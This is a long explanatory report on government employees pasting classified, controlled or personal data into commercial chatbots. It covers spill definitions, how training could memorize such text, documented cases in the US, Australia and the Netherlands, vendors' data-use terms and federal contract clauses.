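# What happens when sensitive government inputs end up in a commercial model's training data

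## What is a spill into a commercial AI model?

Government employees use commercial chatbots to summarize reports, tidy letters and check contract clauses, and some of the text they paste in is not public. A *sensitive government input* is non-public government text or files, classified or not, that someone submits to an AI service. If the service isn't approved to hold the material, the result is a *spill*, the security term for protected information that has moved onto the wrong system. A misdirected e-mail can also cause a spill, but some AI vendors train later models on what their users type, so the text could influence a model that anyone with an account can query.

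The spill is complete once the text reaches the vendor's servers, even if the vendor never trains a model on it. Any training may happen weeks or months later.

### What the US government protects

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall within one of eight subject areas, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. "Confidential" here is a legal classification level and has little to do with the "confidential" label on company contracts.

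Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below these levels. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines it as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Taxpayer records and bids in a live procurement are typical examples. A uniform set of controls applies to "CUI Basic", while "CUI Specified" is material for which the underlying law sets its own controls. Agencies may not impose CUI controls on unclassified information without a law or policy behind them, even if an official considers the information sensitive.

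Before the CUI program, agencies invented their own labels, and "for official use only" (FOUO) was a common one. The Defense Department no longer accepts it. According to the DoD CUI Program's *For Official Use Only (FOUO)*, someone has to check old FOUO material against the official registry of CUI categories to determine whether it is CUI, and only some of it will qualify. Not every agency has stopped using the old label, so documents marked FOUO still circulate. When an official uploads FOUO files, as the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA did in 2025, the label alone does not show how much legal protection the files have.

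Rewording a document does not remove its protection. Under Obama's order, people who summarize classified material must copy its markings onto the new text, and the CUI rule counts paraphrase as "re-use", which is a form of handling. Facts that are individually unclassified can become classified when combined, which matters for a long chat that draws on several documents. DoD's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a two-page job aid, reminds officials that leaked information also remains classified or controlled, so an agency cannot treat a spilled memo as public.

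The official meaning of spillage has widened. A 2015 definition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists in its glossary under *spillage*, covered only classified information. The 2022 wording, in NIST's *contamination* entry, adds controlled unclassified information (CUI). It defines spillage as a security incident that transfers either kind of information onto a system "not authorized to store or process" it. The system need not belong to the government; the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* already covered private systems in 2006.

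None of these definitions depends on intent or on whether an outsider reads the text. Some spills begin with an honest mistake. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *IR-9 Information Spillage Response* includes the standard federal description, in which someone sends information they believe is at one sensitivity level and it later turns out to be at a higher one.

In a hypothetical case, a contracting officer, an official who signs contracts for an agency, pastes a four-page CUI memo into a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary. The memo contains a nine-digit account number and a paragraph that appears in no other document. Because the agency has not approved the chatbot for CUI, pasting the memo is already a spill, whatever the vendor does next.

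### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and the code that uses them to turn input text into output text. The code splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly end with "right", "around" or "back". The same question can therefore produce different answers.

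Training begins with weights that give nearly random guesses. For each stretch of training text, the software checks what probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next, and computes a loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens of the text and $p$ is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it. The loss is small when the model assigned the real text a high probability. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. The formula does not distinguish the grammar of a sentence from an account number inside it, so better prediction of either one lowers the loss.

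Vendors train models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of that model's training text as more than ten trillion tokens. The four-page memo is roughly 2,500 tokens, so it would make up at most one part in four billion of such a corpus. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on far smaller sets of examples, often a request paired with a good answer, so that the model follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers to prompts, people or software score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are usually called "post-training".

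User conversations can serve as material at any of these stages, though the memo would play a different part in each:

- In pretraining, the memo would be plain text for the model to predict, token by token, account number included.
- In fine-tuning, it would more likely be the request half of an example, with the chatbot's summary as the answer. Many set-ups compute the loss on the answer alone, and then the memo's details matter mainly where the summary repeats them.
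- In reinforcement learning, it could be a prompt to which the model tries out new answers, or part of a comparison in which a user preferred one reply to another.

It is hard to tell which of these the large vendors do. The European Union requires them to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content. The template for these summaries, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has a section on user data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Meta answers "yes" to training on users' prompts. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google lists chats with its Gemini apps as training data and elsewhere distinguishes pretraining data from post-training data, but does not say which of the two includes the chats. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) comes closest to naming a stage. Anthropic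 lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the texts used to train Claude Opus 5, and separately confirms that it may use chats when a user permits it or sends feedback, but it does not specify whether the prompts include users' own.

Outside reviewers have complained about this vagueness. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, collected 80 of the summaries and gave none of these four companies' summaries better than a C+ for transparency. A contracting officer's agency can learn from public documents that chats of this kind may enter training, but not in which role.

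### Prompt, stored copy and weights

News reports about data "fed into" a chatbot tend not to distinguish between a prompt that the model processes once, a copy on the vendor's servers, and a trace in the model's weights. These arise at different times, and removing one may not remove the others.

When the contracting officer presses Enter, the vendor's computers convert the memo to tokens and run them through the model. This does not itself change the model's weights. The chatbot can still answer follow-up questions about the memo because the service runs the earlier part of the conversation through the model again each time. Some services also save notes from past chats (OpenAI calls them "memories") and add them to the same user's later prompts, so if the chatbot brings up the memo a week later in the officer's own account, that isn't evidence that the model was trained on it.

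An AI model can be designed to learn while people use it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, mentions a chatbot that learned from its users on a social media platform and soon became notorious for offensive replies. But the big commercial services do not appear to work that way. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* attributes ChatGPT's improvement to "further training" on conversations, which is a separate step from answering them.

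OpenAI ticked "no" for training GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model and "yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The "no" is expected, since the public could hardly have chatted with the model before its release. Chats with one model can help train a later one, and the gap between collecting data and releasing a model can be short. OpenAI gathered some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as 6 August 2026 and put the model on the European market on 3 September, though it does not say when the chats took place.

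The stored copy is ordinary text in a log, a backup or an account's chat history, and it exists whether or not anyone trains on it. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that users can switch off training and keep their history, so the vendor still holds the text. OpenAI allows authorized staff to open consumer content for purposes that include user support and legal matters, and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review or use. The memo may therefore reach a human reader outside the government with no model involved, and for many spills this could well be the more pressing danger.

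Some business AI services do not train on customers' prompts. Google Cloud, for instance, does not train or fine-tune its underlying models on prompts sent to Gemini for Google Cloud, so those prompts do not enter the models' weights. Sending sensitive information to such a service is still a spill if the agency had not approved the system for that kind of information.

Stored text can leave a trace in a model's weights only if the vendor puts it into a training set and trains on it. Anthropic promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it will not use a deleted conversation for future model training. That promise helps if the officer deletes the chat before training. If a model has already trained on the memo, deleting the chat removes the stored copy but does not change the weights.

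A model can repeat some of its training data, even though nobody could open its weights and search for the memo. OpenAI's official explanation is that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, and that training only adjusts parameters to reflect patterns. This is right as a description of the file format but goes too far as reassurance. On the same page, OpenAI says it removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of models repeating training data, which would be pointless if they could not repeat any. One developer likewise told GAO that it tests its model for memorization of personal information.

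*Memorization* means that a model's weights encode a specific training text, so that the model gives the text a far higher probability than it would have without training on it. For example, a model with no information about the random nine-digit account number in the memo should give the correct digits a probability of about one in a billion. A model that gives them a probability of one in ten after the words that precede them in the memo has memorized the number. *Extraction* is getting a model to output memorized training text, exactly or nearly so. *Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, and it can succeed even when the model never outputs the text. *Unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces the model that training without those data would have produced,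 usually by retraining, while approximate unlearning edits the existing weights to imitate that result.

The memo's account number is useless to a thief unless every digit is right, but even a loose paraphrase of its distinctive paragraph could reveal the substance. Vendors filter personal information before training, but an expert told GAO that an identification number is harder to find and remove than an e-mail address. A filter built to find personal data is also unlikely to catch a paragraph of official prose. Anthropic also detaches chats from the user's ID before using them, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training?*. This protects the officer's identity but not the memo's contents, and it may make the memo harder to locate afterwards.

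### What the agency needs to know

The agency's security staff might first ask whether anything like this has happened before and what came of it. Then they have to work out what could happen to the memo. Did the vendor's terms and the account's settings allow training on it? If it entered a training set, would a model memorize a text that appears there only once or a few times? Could a stranger who has never seen the memo extract the account number or the paragraph from the trained model? Could the agency find out whether a model had been trained on the memo? A leak through the model requires the vendor to train on the text, the model to memorize it and someone to extract it, so its likelihood depends on all three.

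The remaining questions are about repair. What can an agency do under current procedures about a spill on a private company's servers? If the memo left a trace in the weights, can unlearning remove it? Would the result count as *sanitization*, which the government defines as making access to data on a storage medium infeasible for a given level of effort? If nobody can remove the text from the model, what can the agency still do to limit the harm?

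## What is known about real cases?

Sensitive government information has reached AI vendors' servers before, but the published accounts don't show what happened to it after that. Four cases are reasonably well documented: uploads by the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two incidents in Australian state governments, and one in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. There appears to be no public case of anyone recovering government text from a model's weights after it was submitted as a prompt.

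### The CISA uploads

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends US federal networks. Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director in May 2025 and soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees at the time, out of concern that outside systems could retain or reuse sensitive information. DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what users type inside federal networks.

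Gottumukkala got his exception, and four DHS officials told Politico that he then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. None of the documents was classified. Politico published the story on 27 January 2026, and TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes it and CISA's response.

The officials and the agency disagree about the dates. The officials said security sensors detected the uploads in August 2025, and one described several alerts in the first week of the month alone. CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception the agency had granted some employees. Both could be right if the sensors flagged July's uploads two or more weeks late, but that is a guess. The dates matter for any clean-up because they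 would help OpenAI find the files and narrow down which later models could have trained on them.

McCarthy also said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", without specifying the controls in the remarks TechRepublic quotes. Someone could have switched off training in the account's settings, in which case the documents should never have been eligible for it. The controls could also have been only sensors monitoring the network. The term "public version" doesn't show which, because it covers free and paid accounts with different settings.

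After the alerts, senior DHS officials opened a review of whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Gottumukkala went over the material with them, and the department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess any damage. DHS policy calls for investigating the cause and effect of such an exposure and then deciding on discipline, which can range from retraining to losing a security clearance. The review's conclusions, if it reached any, are not public.

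It is therefore uncertain whether this met the official definition of a spill. That depends on whether the files qualified as CUI, which the FOUO marking does not establish, and on whether the exception covered files of this kind or only the use of the tool.

Senator Charles Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 asking for a list and copies of every uploaded document, an unredacted copy of the review, and the records behind the exception, including its intended and actual scope. He also asked whether anyone had tried to contact OpenAI about "removing the documents from their platform" and, if not, why not. Such a request to OpenAI, even if successful, would have removed only the stored copies. Grassley set a deadline of 19 February, but CISA does not appear to have published a reply.

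### A child protection report in Victoria

The most thoroughly investigated case concerns a single court report. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, reconstructed the case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

Around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offenses. A team manager approved the report and the department submitted it. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of a hearing and noticed strange language and a poor risk assessment. The report credited the parents with providing "age-appropriate toys", but the toy was a doll that the father had used for sexual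 purposes.

The lawyer noticed the problem by reading what ChatGPT had written. The department's logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not the contents of prompts, so it had no technical means of detecting what the worker had typed. It also had no specific rules on when staff could use such tools and had not blocked them.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check this directly. A ChatGPT user can see past prompts in their own account, but the employer cannot, even when the employee logs in on a work computer. The worker's resignation also limited how much the department could ask.

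OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other personal details. Names appeared frequently in the passages that looked machine-written, and colleagues indicated that the worker had typed clients' names into ChatGPT when demonstrating it to them. OVIC also doubted that someone who used the tool to save time would have removed every identifying detail and put them all back afterward. This reasoning is persuasive, but the conclusion is still an inference. In its formal response, the department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles but maintained that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had ever entered personal information.

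To look for more cases, the department had senior staff review 796 that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They found 100 with signs that someone may have used ChatGPT, such as American spelling, unusual terms and overly flattering descriptions of parents. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor casework. A more basic problem is that a phrase like "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing" may suggest that a chatbot wrote the sentence, but it does not show which facts the worker entered to get it.

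Logs covering the whole department from July to December 2023 showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website. In April 2024 the chief information officer e-mailed them to ask how they were using such tools, and ten replied.

The department withdrew the court report, submitted a replacement, and notified the affected people and OVIC. The errors did not change the court's decisions about the child. OVIC ordered the department to bar child protection staff from using public AI text tools and to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, until 5 November 2026.

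These measures apply to future prompts. OVIC wrote that OpenAI now held the text already submitted and could decide how to use it further. OVIC seems to have inferred this from how the service works and from OpenAI's published policies. Its investigators met senior department employees, studied the department's documents and sent the department written questions, but OVIC does not mention anyone asking OpenAI what it held or asking it to delete the text. OVIC's more recent guidance, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), still cites the case and warns that text entered into public tools is likely to be stored outside the state, often under weaker privacy laws.

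### A spreadsheet in New South Wales

The New South Wales case involved far more people, and in this case the authorities know which file left the agency. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded an Excel spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The file came from a program for flood-affected homes in the north of the state. According to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with information about 2,031 people. The spreadsheet included names, addresses, dates of birth, some health information and comments on people's finances, but no passport, tax file, Medicare or driver's license numbers.

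The file has about six times as many rows as affected people, so some people's details may appear several times. This repetition could matter if a model ever trained on the file.

The public learned of the upload in early October 2025, more than six months after it happened, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). On its page about the breach, the Authority calls ChatGPT an "unsecured" tool that it had not authorized, but it does not say how it discovered the upload or what type of ChatGPT account the worker used.

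The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it had no evidence the information was public but could not rule this out. Forensic analysts then established whose data the file contained, and Cyber Security NSW, the state's cybersecurity office, began monitoring the internet and the dark web for the data. The Authority later reported no evidence that the data was publicly available online or that a third party had accessed it, and said it believed the risk of misuse was low. "Third party" here must mean someone other than OpenAI, which received the file.

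This monitoring is useful against a thief who posts the spreadsheet or offers it for sale, but it would not detect a model that could complete one of the spreadsheet's rows, because the model produces that text only when prompted. The finding of no public exposure is therefore very weak evidence that the data is absent from the model's weights. The NSW Reconstruction Authority does not mention asking OpenAI to delete the file or asking whether the company had used it for training.

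An independent review found weaknesses in the Authority's governance, training and data security. The Authority has since limited manual downloads from its core systems, tightened access permissions and added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. The download limits may be the more durable fix, since they also help against AI services that nobody has blocked yet.

### Eindhoven, and a question about the White House

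Much less detail is available about Eindhoven. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, an article for a Dutch law firm, reports that the municipality disclosed a data leak after employees put personal data about residents and colleagues into public AI tools. Westhoeve blames ignorance and convenience, not malice. The scope and impact were unclear. Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*, a post on a vendor's blog, writes that the municipality found the uploads through an analysis and afterward allowed only Microsoft's Copilot, inside its own secured environment. It is not clear what happened to the vendors' copies.

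The Dutch data protection authority had already placed Eindhoven under intensified supervision. According to Privacy-Web, a Dutch privacy site, the regulator doubted a survey of the municipality's privacy culture because few people took part and it focused on information security. The site also reports that further research found that departments knew too little about privacy. After about two years of improvements, the regulator decided that the municipality had met all its conditions and ended the supervision, apparently in October 2025, though Privacy-Web prints the year as 2026. Meeting the regulator's conditions on policy and organization evidently did not guarantee that employees would keep personal data out of a chatbot.

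In late October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of chatbots. They cited press reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

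These reports do not show that anyone gave Grok a protected document. A question alone can be sensitive if it reveals an operation the government is considering, but public information does not establish whether this one did or what else the conversation contained.

Raskin and Garcia also asked about past chatbot incidents and about how the White House retains AI prompts and outputs. They argue that these prompts and outputs are presidential records, which the White House must preserve by law. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises other agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records when officials rely on them for decisions or official business, but that the agencies judge for themselves when that applies. Better record-keeping would also help with spills. If the Victorian department had kept its own copy of the worker's prompts, OVIC would not have had to infer their contents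 from the prose of a court report.

### Why the absence of a confirmed leak is weak evidence

In the cases where it is public how the exposure was discovered, the agency's own side found it, through sensors at DHS, a lawyer in Victoria and an analysis in Eindhoven. None of these cases began with a stranger seeing government text in a chatbot's answer. This is mildly reassuring, but it also reflects where people looked. OVIC and the NSW Reconstruction Authority describe no attempt to test whether a model could reproduce the submitted text, and DHS has not released its review.

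The published cases are also surely a small share of the real ones. Victoria's came to light because ChatGPT wrote something so inappropriate that a lawyer questioned it. A competent draft based on the same confidential facts would probably have passed unquestioned, though the disclosure to OpenAI would have been just as large. The published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often spills happen, let alone how often a spill leads to a leak.

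To confirm that a model had leaked an input from its weights, investigators would first need the exact text that the employee submitted, which was unavailable in Victoria. They would then need to get the model to reproduce that text in an account that had never held it, with web search switched off, to rule out a saved note or a web page as the source. They would also have to rule out other copies that the vendor might have collected, which could be difficult for contracting documents that may have gone to several bidders, and easier for an internal spreadsheet. The vendor's training records would be the most direct way to confirm that the submitted copy was the source, but an agency would need the vendor's cooperation to see them.

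## Which submitted texts become training data?

A submitted text can become training data only if the vendor's terms and the account's settings allow it and the vendor then selects it. Most large vendors train on chats from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user turns training off. They generally don't train on business customers' prompts, and federal contracts are supposed to forbid it. Whether the contracting officer's memo could reach a model's weights therefore depends largely on which account the officer used to submit it.

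### From the chat window to the training run

If the officer uses a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI first saves the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat, even an archived one, stays on file until the user deletes it. OpenAI also keeps the chatbot's summary, so it holds both the memo text the officer pasted and a reworded version.

Vendors also screen chats for abuse, usually with software first and then with human reviewers, who read some of the chats the software flags. Official material may well trigger these filters more often than ordinary text, since much of it concerns weapons, hacking or crime. Even if a vendor never trains on a flagged chat, it can keep the chat longer than others and show it to human reviewers.

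Even if the chat is now eligible for training, OpenAI may not use it. The company says only that it "may use" prompts, replies, images and files from personal accounts. No large vendor appears to publish the share it selects, but a rough calculation suggests that most chats never enter a training set in full. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted about 18 billion messages a week from personal accounts in July 2025. If a message and its reply average 500 tokens, which is a guess, that makes more than a trillion tokens a day. Ten trillion tokens, the minimum OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra's training text, would hold about eight days of chats. A corpus ten times that size, filled only with chats, would hold less than three months of them.

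Vendors choose training texts selectively, presumably preferring competent prose, difficult tasks and conversations that users have rated. A four-page contract memo with a precise request attached may therefore be more likely to be chosen than the average chat.

Before training, vendors try to remove some personal details and may unlink the chat from the user's account. OpenAI normally schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, but makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and unlinked from the account. Deleting one of those chats therefore doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will remove the sensitive text in it.

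Vendors also remove duplicates. A memo pasted once has no duplicates at first, but one chat can produce several training examples. If the officer asks nine follow-up questions, a vendor could cut the chat into ten examples, one for each reply, each beginning with the memo. The large vendors don't appear to disclose whether they split chats this way or whether their duplicate filters would catch the repeated memo.

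The training run comes last. Until then, the vendor can still drop the memo from the training set.

### OpenAI's rules for each type of account

OpenAI's rules on training with submitted text differ between its products, probably more than many users realize. The table covers ChatGPT accounts and the API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send prompts to OpenAI's models.

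| Account or mode | Training by default | What changes the default | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | The user switches off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat | No | The user saves the chat, and the account's usual setting then applies | A safety copy for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | The organization agrees to share data | Depends on the workspace's policy and on what users delete |
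| API | No | The organization agrees to share data | Usually 30 days for abuse monitoring, but some functions store data until the customer deletes it |

Paying for an account does not by itself keep submitted text out of training data. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* groups the paid Plus and Pro plans with the free version, so an agency that reimburses an employee's Plus subscription is paying for a consumer account.

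The opt-out applies only to new conversations. If the officer pastes the memo on Monday and switches off training on Tuesday, Monday's chat is still eligible for training, so the officer needs to delete it as well. Voice conversations have a separate control.

OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, even if the user had turned training off. If an officer turns training off but then gives a thumbs down to a bad summary of a memo, the whole memo becomes eligible for training. Messages to OpenAI's customer support may also become training material if the account's training setting is on, so pasting the memo into a request for its removal could make it eligible too.

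Text from business and API customers can be used for training only if the customer opts in, but some do. OpenAI invites organizations to share feedback, evaluation data, fine-tuning data or API traffic, either for a single project or for the whole organization. An agency that uses OpenAI's models through a contractor's software should therefore ask the contractor how it has set these controls.

The API's 30-day retention period has exceptions. Approved customers can get "zero data retention" for some functions, which means OpenAI keeps no log of the content. But OpenAI stores data sent through its conversations function until the customer deletes it, and does not offer zero retention there. OpenAI may therefore hold much more text from one government application than from another built on the same API.

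### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic used to be stricter than OpenAI about training on consumer chats. Before August 2025 it did not train its general models on them unless the user had opted in or sent feedback, though it could use flagged chats to improve its safety systems. On 28 August 2025 it announced new consumer terms and asked users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats. The switch in the notice was set to "on" by default. Existing users had until 28 September to choose, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October.

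Anthropic also extended its data retention period to five years for users who allowed training and kept its 30-day rule for those who refused. The new terms covered new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Someone who pasted a document into Claude in 2024 and asked another question in the same chat a year later could therefore make the document eligible for training. Anthropic excluded its API and its business, education and government products from the change. Under its 2025 terms, it could keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

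Under Google's 2025 consumer terms, the Gemini apps saved an adult user's chats for 18 months by default, and Google used some of them to improve its models. Users could turn this off for future chats, which Google then kept for up to 72 hours. If human reviewers had selected a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. For an agency trying to retrieve a memo, this exception may matter more than the training setting.

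Google could use prompts sent through the unpaid version of the Gemini API to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them, but it did not train on prompts sent through the paid version. A government developer who tests an application with real documents on the unpaid version could therefore expose them to training and human review without opening a chatbot. Under its Workspace terms, Google could not train on customers' content without permission.

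Meta gave consumers the least control. In 2025 its American users had no general setting to keep their chats with Meta AI out of training, although Europeans could file an objection. xAI trained on consumer conversations with Grok by default but let users opt out. It also offered a private mode and said it would delete those chats within 30 days. It promised business customers not to train on their content.

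Vendors often revise these terms, as Anthropic did. An agency investigating a spill needs the terms that applied on the day of the upload, plus any later changes that cover existing chats.

### What federal contracts forbid

Agencies that buy an AI service can negotiate better terms than these, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them to do so in memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025. Their AI contracts must permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency inputs, and the resulting outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum applies to solicitations issued since about October 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. Because it is an instruction to agencies, it binds a vendor only through the vendor's contract with an agency.

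The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that the whole federal government can buy from, has since written a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001. GSA issued a draft on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. At the end of September, GSA released the final text in a memo, RGO-2026-01, as a *class deviation*. A class deviation is an authorized departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

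The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" an AI model as the first prohibited use of government data, even if a third party operates the model. The draft defines government data as everything the government submits, from prompts to whole documents, and everything the system produces in response. The June draft kept the ban. It also barred contractors from selling or licensing the data, or passing it to anyone the contract does not authorize, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Will's account of the changes made after June doesn't mention any weakening of the training ban, so it presumably remains in the final clause, perhaps in different words.

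GSA's March draft allowed a vendor to fine-tune a model specifically for the government, as long as only the government could use the result. If an official's feedback contained government data, the vendor could use it only to perform the contract, a limit that consumer accounts lacked.

**Deletion and proof.** The March draft required a vendor to delete all government data and custom-made models when the contract ended, including "all copies, backups and derivatives", and to certify this in writing to the contracting officer. The June draft kept both duties. The final clause is more specific and lists "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" (quoted in Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, often for search. The clause still covers copies, backups and derivatives, and the government can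 direct otherwise in writing.

Zava describes the required proof as written documentation of the deletion, whereas both drafts had asked for a certification. An itemized record could be more useful to a security office than a certificate. But Zava advises buyers to settle the format before signing, because a vendor might otherwise provide a record that lists only the uploaded files.

This deletion duty has two limits for spills. First, it takes effect only when the contract ends, which could be years after someone submits the wrong document. Second, although a vendor can discard a model it fine-tuned for one agency, the duty is much harder to apply if the vendor broke the ban and trained its general commercial model on the memo. Both drafts left ownership of base models with the contractor, though a lawyer could argue that a model trained on the memo is a "derivative" of government data.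 Even then, a vendor seems very unlikely to withdraw its main product over four pages of text.

The March draft required vendors to notify the contracting officer and complete CISA's reporting form within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident, then send daily updates until they had resolved it. The June draft kept the same deadline and form, according to Parker Poe (2026), and added a separate 72-hour notice for any known failure by a company in the supply chain to follow the clause. The final version requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a "material violation of the clause", according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Training a commercial model on agency prompts would surely be such a violation.

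A vendor can report only what it notices, though, and GSA has deliberately made vendors less likely to read government text. In the March draft, GSA restricted human review to what was strictly necessary and required vendors to log it. In the June draft, GSA asked for technical controls that would stop staff from viewing the data at all. This is sensible protection against snooping, but it means that a vendor will probably not notice when an official submits a document the system isn't approved to hold, so the agency has to catch that itself.

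The March draft also required vendors to preserve relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. If those logs contain the misplaced text, an agency that wants it deleted immediately would have to reconcile that with the preservation requirement.

GSA's June draft would have exempted AI features inside common commercial products such as word processors. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so a "summarize" button in an office program can fall under it if AI is a material feature of what the government is buying.

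However, the clause does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. It may therefore not cover a consultant who runs an agency's draft report through their firm's own chatbot, although other contract terms, including those on CUI, could still apply.

GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities, priorities or methods. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. She told Will that the definition helps clarify which information needs protection.

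### Why personal accounts fall outside the contract

None of these terms helps if the officer used a personal account. The GSA clause is part of an agreement between the government and a vendor. A personal account is governed by the consumer terms the officer accepted at sign-up, and the agency is not a party to them.

The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including click-through agreements, but only where it applies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that "government data" in the June draft generally meant inputs and outputs provided or created under the relevant contract, and excluded information generated outside it. A memo pasted into a personal account at home falls outside the contract, and one pasted into the same account from an office computer most likely does too.

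Text that an employee enters through a consumer account can become training data even if the vendor also has a federal contract. OpenAI could promise an agency never to train on its prompts and still train on a chat from an employee's Plus account, without breaking either that promise or its consumer terms. The employee would have broken the agency's rules, but OpenAI would often have no way of knowing that the text belonged to the government.

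The agency can still ask the vendor to delete the memo and keep it out of training, and a vendor that wants government business has good reason to cooperate. But the GSA clause doesn't give the agency the right to require either step, or to receive a deletion record or a notice within 72 hours.

### How stored copies leak without any training

Switching off training does little to protect the copy stored on the vendor's servers. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Anyone who found a government memo in such a database could have read it in full, without having to extract fragments from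 a model.

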